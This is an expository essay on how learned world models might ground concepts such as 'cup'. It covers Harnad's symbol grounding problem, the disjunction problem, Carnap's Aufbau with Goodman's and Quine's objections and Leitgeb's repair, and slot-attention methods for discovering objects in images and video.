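# Grounding concepts in learned world models: from raw data or from social interaction

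## What it means for a learned concept to be grounded

In the philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence, grounding is whatever connects an internal state or a word to the thing it stands for. When a person thinks about a cup, some brain state is about cups rather than bowls or nothing at all. AI systems trained to predict what a camera will record next, or what a robot's push will do, also have some internal states that vary with the presence of cups. Researchers disagree about what would make such a state a concept of a cup. Some hold that a learner can build the concept from sensory data alone. Others hold that the learner has to act on cups, or interact with other agents who respond to the same cups and can contradict the learner.

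### World models

A world model is the part of a learned system that represents hidden states of its environment and how they change, so that the system can make predictions. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person asking a robot to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. The robot has to represent where the cup is, that it persists over time, and how it behaves when gripped. The request contains almost none of this information, and a single camera image contains only some of it.

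*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) bases its formal definition on a loop between an agent and its environment. At each moment the environment is in a state s that the agent cannot see. The agent receives an observation o, with probability O(o | s), and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). If a teapot hides a cup, s includes the cup's position, o is a picture of a teapot, and a might be a push. A world model contains an estimate of s and working approximations of O and P. A program that only labels photographs of cups has no world model in this sense, because it has no rule for how the state changes. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) makes the same distinction.

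*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) adds a consistency requirement. Let h be the encoder, the function that turns an observation x into an internal state, and let f be the learned rule for how internal states change. If action a turns the observation x into x′, then f(h(x), a) should equal h(x′). For example, the internal state predicted for after a push should match the one encoded from observing the scene after the push. An encoder that maps every scene to the same point meets this requirement trivially, so the internal states must also preserve differences that exist in the environment.

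Researchers use the term "world model" in different ways. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that vision researchers may judge a world model by how faithful its generated frames look, while researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward) judge it by task performance, so two reports of progress may be unrelated. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) leave actions out and ask only whether a network represents the current state of the world. Their criterion requires that a simple function, such as a linear one, can read that state from the network's internal activity but not from the raw input, since otherwise the information was already available in the input and the network has learned nothing. They do not infer a world model from good performance. A tic-tac-toe program could predict every next board position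 perfectly by looking it up in a table, and it would be odd to say that the program has a model of the game.

### Concepts, and Harnad's dictionary

A concept is an internal representation that groups things together and can be reused in many predictions or judgments. A circuit that detects cups and triggers a grasp is only a detector, because a concept of a cup could also be used to predict that the cup will hold coffee and will break on a stone floor. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this kind of recombination as central, and distinguishes a concept from the *conceptions* that go with it, which are the typical features, remembered examples and small theories a thinker uses to sort things. Two people can use different information to sort cups and still think about the same things. So a researcher who finds the features a network uses to sort cups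 has found its conception, but has not yet established what the representation refers to.

Some philosophers reject internal representations altogether. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe two rival views. On one, the concept of a cat is an ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. On the other, concepts are abstract objects, roughly the meanings of words. They say that cognitive science treats concepts as representations by default. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities can still follow most of the dispute, because the evidence for a representation is usually what the learner can do.

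The classic statement of this problem is *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, in which the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked how symbols that a program manipulates only by their shape could mean anything to the program itself, rather than only to the people who read its output. He compared this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains words only with other words, so the learner never connects any of them to the things they refer to.

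Harnad's own remedy was to ground names in sensory input. The learner first forms analog copies of the patterns that objects project onto its sense organs. These copies are enough to judge whether two inputs are alike, but not to identify which inputs are horses, because the shapes of horses blend into those of mules and donkeys. To identify horses, the learner must filter the copies down to invariant features, which reliably distinguish members of a category from anything it could confuse with them. Names attach to these filtered representations, so combinations of names are also connected to sensory input. If "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded in this way, then "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one at first sight. Harnad proposed that a neural network would find the invariant features by training on examples, with feedback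 indicating their names. Those names have to come from outside the images, and in childhood they usually come from another person.

Later discussion conflates three senses of grounding, the perceptual, the referential and the social. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish these from two others, which link words to other words and words to databases. Perceptual grounding, which they call sensorimotor, links a word to sensory or motor representations inside the same system. They object that Harnad's remedy stops there, and that a link between two representations does not explain how either one connects to the world. Referential grounding is that connection to the world. They explain it causally, by the information a state carries about its causes (as smoke carries information about fire), the system's use of that information, and the system's history.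 Social grounding occurs when two speakers adjust to each other until they use a word for the same thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this presupposes that each speaker's own representations already have content, which defenders of a social account deny. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, suggest that language models can avoid the whole problem by using content that people have already grounded.

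### Cups, or cups and cup-like images?

The simplest causal theory of meaning can't explain how a learner could misapply a concept. It says that an internal state stands for cups because cups cause it, but photographs of cups and sugar bowls in bad light cause it too. If the state means *cup*, the learner is mistaken when a sugar bowl causes it. But the state could just as well mean *cup or cup-like image or dimly lit bowl*, in which case the learner has never made a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or", and Jerry Fodor gave it its best-known form in 1984.

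The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes several kinds of causes that can activate a concept without being what the concept represents. Someone can mistake a fox for a dog, drugs and electrodes can act directly on the brain, and a question about a dog's name can bring dogs to mind. Intermediate causes are a particular problem for a machine that learns from video. A cup affects the internal state through an image on a retina or a sensor, and the state correlates with the image at least as well as with the cup.

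Measuring the correlation between an internal state and a stimulus more accurately does not settle what the state represents. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a person in prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object that is on the right. This person's internal state carries as much information about the stimulus as that of someone without the glasses, so the amount of information cannot explain why the person wearing them is wrong. Li and colleagues use the example of a network trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to be an excellent indicator of whether a review was favourable. They treat it as a model of the writer's state of mind, but its activity alone would fit *favourable wording* just as well.

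One reply counts only causes that operate under normal conditions, such as good light and a short distance. This rules out the sugar bowl seen in dim light but not the retinal image, since even in perfect light a cup affects the viewer through an image. A more promising reply appeals to function and holds that a state means whatever evolution or learning kept it for tracking. Nobody can drink from an image, so a state that has survived because it guides drinking has survived because of cups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no general agreement on any of the solutions, but the appeal to function suggests where to look for grounding. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), which draws here on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, even a system with no relevant history can acquire content once it interacts with its environment, learns from feedback and settles into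 stable patterns of success and failure.

That seems to favour learners that act, but not conclusively. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that, in limited domains, training on prediction alone may select for internal states that track the world.

### A learner that never sees a bare saucer

Two learners might watch recordings of a table that show it empty, with a cup alone, or with a cup on a saucer, but never with a saucer alone. One might summarise the recordings with two hidden variables, cup and saucer, each present or absent. The other might use a single variable with three values: nothing, plain cup, and cup with a disc at its foot. Both models fit every frame equally well. They differ when someone lifts a cup off its saucer, which the recordings never show, because the single variable has no value for a saucer alone on the table.

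Call a concept reliable if it passes four tests.

*Re-identification* means recognising the same cup from a new angle, after a teapot has hidden it, and again the next morning. This is harder when there are two identical cups. A learner that responds "cup" each time has recognised the kind of object, but may not know whether it is seeing the same cup or the other one.

*Separation* means that the learner can tell the thing apart from what regularly accompanies it. To test this, the examiner must put a bare saucer on the table, because no frame from the original recordings can reveal a failure. A learner with the single variable may well report a cup.

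One check on grounding is whether the learner can predict what happens when someone intervenes in a scene. For example, lifting a cup leaves its saucer behind, but pulling the saucer moves the cup too. Researchers also intervene inside a network, altering the activity thought to represent the cup to see whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues regard this as an important check that the representation plays a causal role, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) goes further and derives a state's content from its causal role. This check differs from the first because a representation can completely control a network's output even when the network's predictions about lifted cups are all wrong.

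A concept passes the *correction* test if someone or something can find the learner's mistakes and the learner can then fix them. This test raises the disjunction problem again, because if a state means "cup or cup-like image", applying it to a photograph of a cup is not a mistake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network that almost, but not perfectly, implements a circuit for deciding whether two shapes are the same. Where the network departs from the circuit, it is natural to say that it misrepresents two different shapes as the same, and this misrepresentation helps explain its wrong answer. Researchers who already know the circuit find that error from outside the network. A robot might find its own error when its gripper closes on a flat photograph, or a companion might tell it that the cup is only a picture.

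### What other people might be needed for

A philosopher can accept that a learner passes all four tests and still deny that it has a concept, partly because the word "need" can refer to several different questions. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) separates the questions of what determines which feature a state represents, what makes error possible, and how a system acquires new concepts. Claims about social interaction conflate these questions, so it helps to distinguish three such claims.

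The strongest claim about social interaction is that there are no concepts without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three reasons to doubt this: thinking creatures appear to have evolved before systems of communication, infants show sophisticated abilities before they speak, and some animals that think may not be social. A defender can answer that infants and solitary animals can usefully tell things apart without having concepts. Test scores alone will not decide the question, because the claim is about what a concept is.

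A more modest claim is that a learner needs other agents to acquire a concept, whatever a concept turns out to be. One solitary learner that passed the tests for cups would refute this claim about cups, provided that passing is enough for having the concept. The two claims also differ on whether a copy of a network that learned among people has concepts. If people matter only for learning, the copy has its concepts as soon as it starts running, but if dealing with others is part of having a concept, the copy may have none until it interacts with someone.

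The weakest claim is that social interaction makes concepts more reliable, or brings them closer to human ones. These are separate benefits, since a machine could reliably sort cups into categories that no person would find natural. An experiment in which communicating agents outscore isolated ones supports this claim but is not evidence for or against the two stronger ones. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that robots trained among people could develop representations better aligned with human ones. They also say that nobody yet knows whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits.

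### Social, interactive and constructional accounts

The social account holds that having concepts requires interaction with other agents who respond to the same things. Externalism, which Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever present in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), is the weaker view that a thinker's environment and society help determine what a thought is about. An externalist can hold that the environment mostly determines this. The philosopher Donald Davidson disagreed, arguing that a thought can be about a cup and not the image on the retina only through what he called triangulation, in which two creatures respond to a common object and to each other's responses.

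On the interactive account, a learner must act on its environment, though it may do so alone. Pezzulo and colleagues defend a version from neuroscience, in which action aligns an animal's internal dynamics with the world. They count training as passive when somebody else selects the data, so a robot that watches a thousand films of hands lifting cups still learns passively. If the robot lifted a cup itself, it would reveal the bare saucer underneath, which the films didn't show.

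The constructional account holds that objects and concepts can be built, by definition or by learning, from one subject's given sensory data. Apart from the names, Harnad's route from the senses upward is largely constructional. In the cups and saucers example, a defender of this account has to find a reason within the recordings to prefer two variables to one, and could point out that the same disc appears under cups of quite different shapes. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap attempted a far stricter construction in 1928, starting from little more than a record of which experiences resemble one another.

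## Carnap's construction of objects from experience

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (The Logical Structure of the World), usually called the *Aufbau*, Carnap tried to show that a few basic concepts are enough to define every other concept that science uses. He called a system of such definitions a constitution system. The definitions form a chain in which a religion, for example, is definable through what its members think and do, their thoughts through the behaviour of their bodies, and their bodies through the sensations of whoever observes them. Repeatedly replacing terms with their definitions would eventually turn a sentence about a religion into an enormously long sentence about one person's experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aufbau*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, he required only that the terms of the long sentence apply to the same things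 as those of the short one, not that the two sentences have the same sense.

Carnap called this a rational reconstruction, an orderly derivation of concepts that people already have, and said that it could depart from the actual process of cognition. He accepted that a system could instead begin with subatomic particles or points of space-time, and he thought that a physical basis would suit the empirical sciences best. He chose private experience because he wanted his definitions to follow the order in which people find things out. People can tell that someone is angry from a face or a voice, and they know about the face by seeing it, so sensations come before bodies, and bodies before other people's minds. Friedman (1987), in *Carnap's Aufbau Reconsidered*, stresses that this starting point was a choice and did not commit Carnap to any doctrine that only experience is real. A flawless *Aufbau*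 would show that the record of one subject's experiences contains enough to define a cup, which a constructional account needs. Because it is a reconstruction, it would still leave open whether a child or a machine could acquire that concept alone.

### From whole experiences to other people

Carnap's basic elements are whole moments of one person's experience. Each contains everything the person is conscious of at that moment, such as the entire visual field, a noise from the street and a queasy stomach. Carnap took Gestalt psychology to have shown that people experience wholes first and pick out parts later, so he treated each experience as a unit with no parts. Earlier empiricists had started from the smallest parts of perception, such as a single coloured dot. Carnap's system doesn't initially assume that the experiences belong to somebody, because he planned to define the self later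 in the construction.

The one basic relation is recollected similarity. It holds between an earlier experience x and a later experience y when the person remembers x, compares it with y and finds the two alike in some respect. For example, x might have a dark blue patch at the upper left of the visual field, and y a light blue patch a little lower down. The relation records only that x and y are alike, so Carnap has to recover the respect in which they are alike from the overall pattern of similarities.

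He does this by treating a quality as the class of all experiences that have it, which he finds with a procedure called quasi-analysis. He then sorts qualities into senses by whether a series of small steps connects them. Such a series connects any two colours, but not a colour and a sound. Carnap identifies sight by its number of dimensions. It has five, two for position in the visual field and three for hue, saturation and brightness, and he claims that no other sense has as many. Friedman notes that the system defines green only later, after physical things, as the colour of foliage.

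Carnap constructs physical things by projecting colours outwards along the subject's lines of sight onto the points of a four-dimensional grid of numbers, with three dimensions for space and one for time. Twelve rules guide the projection. For example, colours should change and move as slowly as possible, and the subject may fill in colours at points that nobody has seen. A visual thing, such as a cup, is then a cluster of neighbouring points whose colours stay fairly stable. The subject's own body is also a visual thing, which Carnap picks out partly because it is always near the point of view and because contact with it coincides with sensations of touch. After adding qualities from the other senses to these things, he replaces colours and textures with the numerical quantities of physics. Pincock points out in *Carnap’s Logical Structure of the World* that Carnap worked out the definitions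 of sensory qualities in detail but only sketched those of physical things.

After constructing physical things, the subject identifies other people's bodies among them and attributes experiences to these people based on what they do and say. A world constructed from those experiences would largely match the subject's own. Carnap called this matching "intersubjective coordination" and held that science is about the world on which all subjects can agree. He constructed cultural objects last, because people learn about a religion, for example, through the thoughts of believers and through their writings and buildings.

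So Carnap's subject constructs physical things, such as cups, before it constructs other people. It needs other people for an objective science, but not for qualities or things. If the lower stages of the construction work, the two stronger claims for social interaction look doubtful, at least for cups. Most of the criticism of the *Aufbau* has been about whether those stages work.

### Quasi-analysis by hand

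The usual way of turning a relation into a set of types works only if the relation sorts everything into separate groups. "Is the same model as" does this for cars, because every car belongs to exactly one group, and the type *VW Beetle* can simply be the group of all Beetles. Similarity is less tidy. Purple resembles red and also resembles blue, though red does not resemble blue. Carnap therefore let the groups overlap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* sets out, a set of experiences forms what he called a similarity circle if it meets two conditions:

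- every two members of the set are similar to each other;
- no experience outside the set is similar to all of its members.

The second condition makes each set as large as it can be. Each of these largest sets stands for a quality.

Suppose someone has five experiences of red, green and blue patches, and two experiences count as similar when they share at least one colour. (This is simpler than Carnap's version, in which close shades also count as similar and a further step narrows a range of shades to an exact one.) The experiences are 1 = {r}, 2 = {r, g}, 3 = {g}, 4 = {g, b} and 5 = {b}. The only input to quasi-analysis is the list of similar pairs (1–2, 2–3, 2–4, 3–4 and 4–5), without the letters.

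Experience 1 is similar only to 2, so nothing can be added to {1, 2}. Experiences 2, 3 and 4 are all similar to one another, and neither 1 nor 5 is similar to all three of them, so {2, 3, 4} is another largest set. The last is {4, 5}. These three sets are exactly the experiences with red, the experiences with green and the experiences with blue. The sets also show that experience 2 has two qualities, because it belongs to two of them, although the list of pairs doesn't describe what is inside any experience.

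### When the pairs mislead

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *The Structure of Appearance* (1951) that this success depends on a fortunate choice of experiences. He called one kind of failure companionship. Let 1 = {cup}, 2 = {cup, saucer} and 3 = {cup, saucer}. All three experiences share the cup, so every pair is similar and the only largest set is {1, 2, 3}, which stands for the cup. The set for the saucer should be {2, 3}, but experience 1 is similar to both members, which breaks the second condition, so the construction misses the saucer.

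The learner who never sees a bare saucer has the same difficulty, and seeing one would solve it in both cases. If we add an experience 4 = {saucer}, it is similar to 2 and 3 but not to 1. The largest sets are then {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, the second of which corresponds to the saucer. Carnap's subject has to wait for such an experience to occur.

The other failure Goodman identified, imperfect community, is worse. Let 1 = {r, g}, 2 = {g, b} and 3 = {r, b}. Experiences 1 and 2 share green, 2 and 3 share blue, and 1 and 3 share red. Every pair is similar, so the only largest set is again {1, 2, 3}, but the three have no colour in common. Quasi-analysis therefore produces a quality that does not exist and misses the three real ones, each of which belongs to only two experiences.

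More experience solves only part of this problem. If the subject also sees a plain red patch, a plain green one and a plain blue one, the procedure recovers the sets for the three real colours. But {1, 2, 3} remains, because none of the new experiences is similar to all three of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with six experiences that shows the same pattern. No later experience could remove the false quality, because a new experience similar to 1, 2 and 3 would be added to the set, which would still contain three experiences with no colour common to all of them.

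Carnap knew about these problems and did not think they mattered much. He expected that a subject with enough varied experiences would avoid them, and said that in the remaining cases actual cognition would go wrong too. His reply is fair for the companionship problem, since someone who had only seen saucers under cups might well lack the concept of a saucer. It is much less convincing for the imperfect community problem, because a person who saw those three pairs of coloured patches would not normally conclude that all three had a colour in common.

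The appeal to varied experience also turned out to be wrong. Leitgeb (2008), in *New Life for Carnap’s Aufbau?*, reports his own earlier theorems on quasi-analysis, which indicate that a subject with realistic experiences would very probably end up with qualities quite different from the intended ones. He attributes this to the list of similar pairs, which does not contain enough information. The examples above support this. The companionship case and the imperfect community case produce the same list, in which 1, 2 and 3 are all similar, and three views of one cup with nothing else in sight would produce it too. No procedure that works from the list alone could tell these cases apart. According to Lam (2018), in *Why “is at”?*, the *Aufbau* provides no way even to detect that one of Goodman's conditions has arisen.

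Recording which *triples* of experiences share a quality would expose the false colour, but a similar error can arise with four experiences if every three share a quality and no quality is common to all four. Leitgeb says that the same limitation affects any similarity relation among a fixed number of whole experiences. Goodman preferred to reverse the construction, starting with sensory qualities and building experiences out of them.

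Goodman also found a fault in Carnap's use of dimension to identify sight. On the standard mathematical definition that Carnap used, any finite collection of points has dimension zero. Carnap assumed that a subject has only finitely many experiences, which yield only finitely many qualities. Sight therefore has dimension zero, like every other sense, so its dimension can't distinguish it from them.

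### Quine and the words "is at"

Willard Van Orman Quine, another American philosopher, attacked the step from colours to physical things. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he took the *Aufbau* as the best attempt to translate every statement about the world into statements about immediate experience. A properly defined word can always be replaced by its definition. Carnap's twelve rules provide no such replacement for "is at" in a sentence such as "white is at point x, y, z at time t". They describe what a good assignment of colours to points would look like as a whole, but not what experiences the sentence about this one point amounts to. Quine concluded that "is at" remained "an added undefined connective".

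Suppose the subject sees a white cup on the table, leaves the room for an hour, and comes back to find a white cup in the same place. Carnap's rules favour assigning white to those points for the whole hour, because colours should change and move as little as possible. White belongs there only because it fits the smoothest overall picture, not because anything the subject experienced during the hour *means* that white was there. Later experiences can change which picture is smoothest. Quine thought this was a good simplified account of what scientists do, and concluded that statements about the external world are tested against experience together, not one at a time.

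Carnap largely conceded the point. In the preface to the second edition he wrote that when he constructed the physical world, he had gone beyond explicit definitions without clearly realising it. Lam thinks Carnap conceded too much, because Quine showed at most that Carnap's particular rules do not supply a translation. To show that the *Aufbau* fails in principle, Quine would also have had to show that Carnap was forced to switch from definitions to general rules, and that no better set of rules was available.

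Other people's reports raise a further problem at this step. Suppose a friend tells the subject that the cup spent the hour in the dishwasher. The subject ought to stop assigning white to those points, but in Carnap's system the construction of the friend already depends on the assignment of colours. Pincock reports that Friedman regards this as a serious technical difficulty, because the construction of the physical world is never finished and so cannot serve as a basis for the later stages. Leitgeb responds by giving the terms levels. The subject first defines a preliminary assignment of colours, uses it to define other people and their reports, and then uses those reports to define a better assignment. This removes the circle and keeps Carnap's order. It also makes a solitary subject's construction of the cup provisional, since other people may correct it. That is compatible with the weakest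 claim about social interaction, that it makes concepts more reliable, but does not support the stronger ones.

### The railway map

Friedman thinks that Goodman and Quine misunderstood the purpose of Carnap's book. Carnap devoted most of his ingenuity to constructions within private experience, before he reached physical objects. If his main purpose had been to reduce the world to sensations, he could have started from sensations and spent his effort on the physical world. Friedman's explanation is that Carnap was mainly concerned with objectivity. Two people's experiences may differ completely in content, and nobody can convey to someone else what blue looks like. But people can share structure, by which Carnap meant the pattern of relations among things. He concluded that every scientific statement must in the end be about structure.

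Carnap illustrated the idea with a map of the Eurasian railway network that shows stations as dots and tracks as lines. The map has no names and its distances are inaccurate, so only the connections are reliable. Carnap suggests that someone trying to match the dots to stations on the actual railway start with the junctions where the most lines meet. If there are twenty junctions with eight lines each, one can count the stations along each line before the next junction. Hardly any two junctions will agree in all eight numbers, and if some do, one can compare their neighbouring junctions, then the neighbours of those, and so on. Eventually nearly every dot has a description that fits only that dot, even though nobody has pointed at a station and said its name.

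Two stations might still occupy exactly matching positions in the network. Carnap would then bring in other relations, from geography and eventually from every other science. He held that if even these did not distinguish the stations, there was no objective difference between them.

Carnap identifies sight in the same way, as the sense with five dimensions, which describes its position in a structure and not what seeing is like. If this worked, the same description would pick out sight for every subject. However, although the railway map leaves out the names of the stations, its reader still has to know that the lines stand for tracks. Similarly, all of Carnap's descriptions depend on a single undefined relation, recollected similarity. Near the end of the book he tried to eliminate this undefined relation too, by defining it as whatever relation has a certain structure.

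Far too many relations have this structure. If the experiences in the list of similar pairs are shuffled, so that 1 takes the place of 4, 4 takes the place of 2, and so on, the new list has exactly the same structure as the original but pairs experiences that may have nothing to do with one another. Max Newman's objection to Bertrand Russell's structuralism rests on a similar abundance of relations. Carnap saw the difficulty and restricted his definition to "founded" relations, which are natural ones that a person can experience. He proposed to count "founded" as a term of logic. Friedman replies that the relations a person can experience are just the ones a person can point to, and Carnap had been trying to avoid relying on pointing.

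On Friedman's reading, the *Aufbau* does not depend on the reduction to sensations, because structural descriptions could start equally well from a physical basis. His reading gives up the idea that the book is mainly a contribution to empiricism, and it exposes a deeper failure in the structural programme. That failure may matter less than it seems, since Friedman himself later thought it less fundamental, according to Pincock, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that structural descriptions remain useful if one empirical relation is left undefined. Even so, all of these readings seem to me to support the same lesson for grounding, that a pattern of relations does not by itself determine which things stand in those relations.

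### Leitgeb's repair

Leitgeb tries to rebuild as much of the *Aufbau* as possible. He first replaces its basic elements, whole experiences, with small pieces of experience, such as a range of reds in the upper left of the visual field that lasts for a few moments. Philosophers call such particular instances of a property tropes. He uses two basic relations. One holds when one piece comes entirely before another in time. The other, qualitative overlap, holds for a set of pieces of any size when some exact quality falls within the range of every piece. He also assumes ordinary set theory.

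The two failures Goodman identified do not arise on this basis. The saucer's patch of white and the cup's patch of white are different elements from the start, even if the subject always sees them together. Overlap applies to whole sets, so three pieces that overlap only in pairs do not count as having a quality in common.

Leitgeb repairs the definition of dimension with a theorem about convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points. If three intervals on a line overlap in pairs, all three share a point. Three discs on a sheet of paper can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, so one has to check discs three at a time. Eduard Helly proved that in n dimensions, if every n + 1 of the convex regions in a finite collection share a point, then all of them do. To find the dimension, Leitgeb looks for the smallest number of pieces that one must check together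 to guarantee that the whole set has a common overlap, and subtracts one. For sight the number should be six, which gives five dimensions. The test works with finitely many pieces, provided that their ranges are convex and sufficiently varied.

To answer Quine, Leitgeb treats the assignment of colours as a theoretical term, like "electron", and borrows a technique from Frank Ramsey. Let A[col] be Carnap's rules for the colour assignment *col*, written out as one long statement, and let B[col] be a sentence that uses it, such as "white is at this point now". The translation is

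∃x (A[x] ∧ B[x]),

or in words, "there is some assignment that obeys Carnap's rules and puts white at this point now". The undefined term has gone, and what remains is a complicated claim about the pattern of the subject's experiences.

Carnap wanted each translation to be true under the same conditions as the original sentence. Leitgeb acknowledges that his own translations preserve only empirical content, the difference that the truth of a sentence would make to possible experience, so a sentence and its translation may differ in truth value. A conjunction can also have a false translation when each of its parts has a true one. This happens with "the underside is white" and "the underside is brown" if one assignment makes the unseen underside of a cup white and another, equally good, makes it brown. Leitgeb does not claim to have reduced cups to experiences, and he leaves for later the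 proof that his translations express something that holds for every subject. His repair therefore covers the part of Carnap's construction that concerns a single subject, but not the agreement between subjects that was supposed to make the construction objective.

The change of basis also has a drawback, because Carnap set out to recover the respects in which experiences are alike from a record that did not mention them, whereas Leitgeb puts much of that information into the basic elements. Leitgeb suggests thinking of the subject as an artificial agent, and quotes the philosopher Clark Glymour's remark that Carnap wrote the first artificial intelligence program. In one of Leitgeb's interpretations, the basic elements are patterns of activity in perceptual detectors, each tuned to a limited range of qualities. An engineer could build such detectors into a machine, but a machine that starts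 from raw images must learn to divide them up, which is the task of neural-network methods such as slot attention.

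## How machines learn objects from images and video

A camera supplies only a grid of numbers, with nothing to mark where a cup ends and its saucer begins. Researchers have built several kinds of neural network that learn to find these boundaries without anyone labelling the objects. Most researchers train the network to reproduce or fill in images or video, then look for objects in what it has learned.

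### Slot attention on a cup and saucer

In *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) first use an ordinary network to turn an image into feature vectors. Each vector is a list of numbers describing the appearance and position of one small patch of the image. The method also uses K other vectors, called slots, each meant to end up describing one object. The slots start with random values, and the method then applies the same update to them three times.

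Each round begins by scoring how well patch i matches slot j:

M_ij = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D

Here x_i is the patch's feature vector, s_j is the slot, k and q are learned linear functions, and D is the length of the vectors they produce. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_m exp(M_im)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of any one patch add up to one, and one slot can gain a patch only if others lose it. Researchers call this competition. Finally, each slot takes a weighted average of the patches:

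w_ij = a_ij / Σ_n a_nj,  u_j = Σ_i w_ij v(x_i)

This time we divide by the slot's total share of all the patches, and v is another learned function. A small recurrent network computes the slot's new value from its old value and the average u_j.

In a simple example, an image has four patches, two on a cup and two on its saucer. Each feature vector has two numbers, the first high for upright surfaces and the second high for flat ones, so the cup patches are (2, 0) and the saucer patches are (0, 2). Two slots happen to start at A = (1, 0.5) and B = (0.5, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the example omits the learned functions and the √D, and each slot moves to its new average.

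A cup patch scores 2 with slot A and 1 with slot B, so its shares are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and 0.27. For a saucer patch, the shares are reversed. Slot A's four shares add up to 2, and dividing each share by this total gives weights of 0.365 for each cup patch and 0.135 for each saucer patch. Slot A's new value is therefore (1.46, 0.54), and slot B's is (0.54, 1.46). Slot A's share of each cup patch rises to 0.86 in the next round and 0.95 in the third. A small chance difference in the starting values has become an almost complete division between cup and saucer. Every slot uses the same learned functions and can hold any object, so if the starting values had been swapped, slot B would have ended up with the cup.

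The result depends heavily on the features. If they recorded only colour, and the cup and saucer were the same white, all four patches would have the same vector. Each slot would then get an equal share of every patch, and no number of rounds could separate the cup from the saucer.

To train the network, Locatello and colleagues decode each slot separately into an image and a mask, which sets how much that image counts at each pixel. They add the masked images together and adjust the whole network until the sum resembles the original. Matching the original doesn't strictly require one object per slot. For the learner that never sees a bare saucer, a slot containing both cup and saucer could reproduce every frame. The design favours separate objects because the slots have limited capacity and each one tends to decode only a region of the image.

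On three collections of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes, the method scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5 on the adjusted Rand index, which measures how well two ways of grouping pixels agree (100 is perfect and 0 is about chance). When a plain network produced the slots without competition, the scores fell to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1. Competition therefore accounts for much of the method's performance, at least in these scenes. The scores leave out the background, and Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, warn that this version of the index favours methods that lump things together. They left the index out of their comparisons, even though their own method doubled the score on one dataset, from 32 to 64.

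### Features from somewhere else

Photographs are much harder. A common measure, mean best overlap, matches each object that a human annotator has outlined with the predicted region that fits it best, divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averages the results. On COCO, a collection of cluttered everyday photographs, Chatzisavvas and colleagues list a score of 17.2 for plain slot attention. A later method, DINOSAUR, scores 32.3. It keeps the slots but reconstructs features from another network, DINO, instead of pixels.

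DINO learned from unlabelled images by producing consistent features for different views of the same image. Its features already tend to be similar within a dog and different between the dog and the grass, so objects are largely separated before the slots receive any input. Slot methods that use a pretrained network like this usually freeze it so that further training can't change it. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual-State Slot Attention* that training the network along with the slots would pull its features towards fine pixel detail and disrupt the grouping that the slots rely on.

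In *FORLA*, Liao, Jogan and colleagues (2025) compared frozen features from different networks by training slot attention on them. On frames from chest surgery, mean best overlap was 31 with DINO's features and 50 with SAM's, while on COCO the two were nearly equal, at 24 and 23. SAM learned to outline objects from about a billion masks. Earlier versions of SAM had produced nearly all of these automatically, after learning from a much smaller number that people had drawn or corrected. The full FORLA system combines features from four networks, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. The slot training is unsupervised, as the researchers say, but some of the features depend, at least indirectly, on people's outlines and words.

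### How many things, and which one is which?

The designer has to choose K, the number of slots, before training, although one photograph may show a single bird and the next a crowded kitchen. In *QASA*, Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that the scores of two leading methods on COCO vary widely as K changes. Their own system starts with 33 slots but, during training, reconstructs each image from only some of them. The selection favors slots whose attention falls mostly within the region where they have a larger share than any other slot. It raised the system's mean best overlap on COCO from 25.5 to 36.7, slightly above the 35.0 of a strong method with a fixed K. That method did slightly better on computer-generated scenes. The number 33 came from the dataset's largest number of masks plus one for the background, although tests on generated scenes suggest that the exact maximum matters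 little.

Even a perfect way of choosing K would not settle what counts as one object. An annotator might outline a cup as a single object or outline its handle separately, making two. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that slot methods often spread one object over several slots. They merge two slots when the regions the slots attend to overlap by more than a threshold. This raised DINOSAUR's mean best overlap from 44.0 to 47.8 on Pascal VOC, another set of photographs. In one picture of a dog, a classifier applied to the original slot gave "sheep" 44 per cent and "dog" 18 per cent. After merging, it gave "dog" 67 per cent. A slot can also cover more than one object, as in a photograph where one slot covered two people and part of their boat.

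Overlap within a single image doesn't show that a cup's handle moves with it when someone lifts it, while the saucer stays on the table. Video can show this, but the model then has to re-identify each object from frame to frame. Most video methods carry each slot's value over to the next frame, so the slot that held the cup should keep holding it, but in practice slots often swap objects. Tran and colleagues attribute this partly to using a single vector for both an object's current appearance and its identity. The vector has to change with the lighting and angle for reconstruction but stay the same for tracking.

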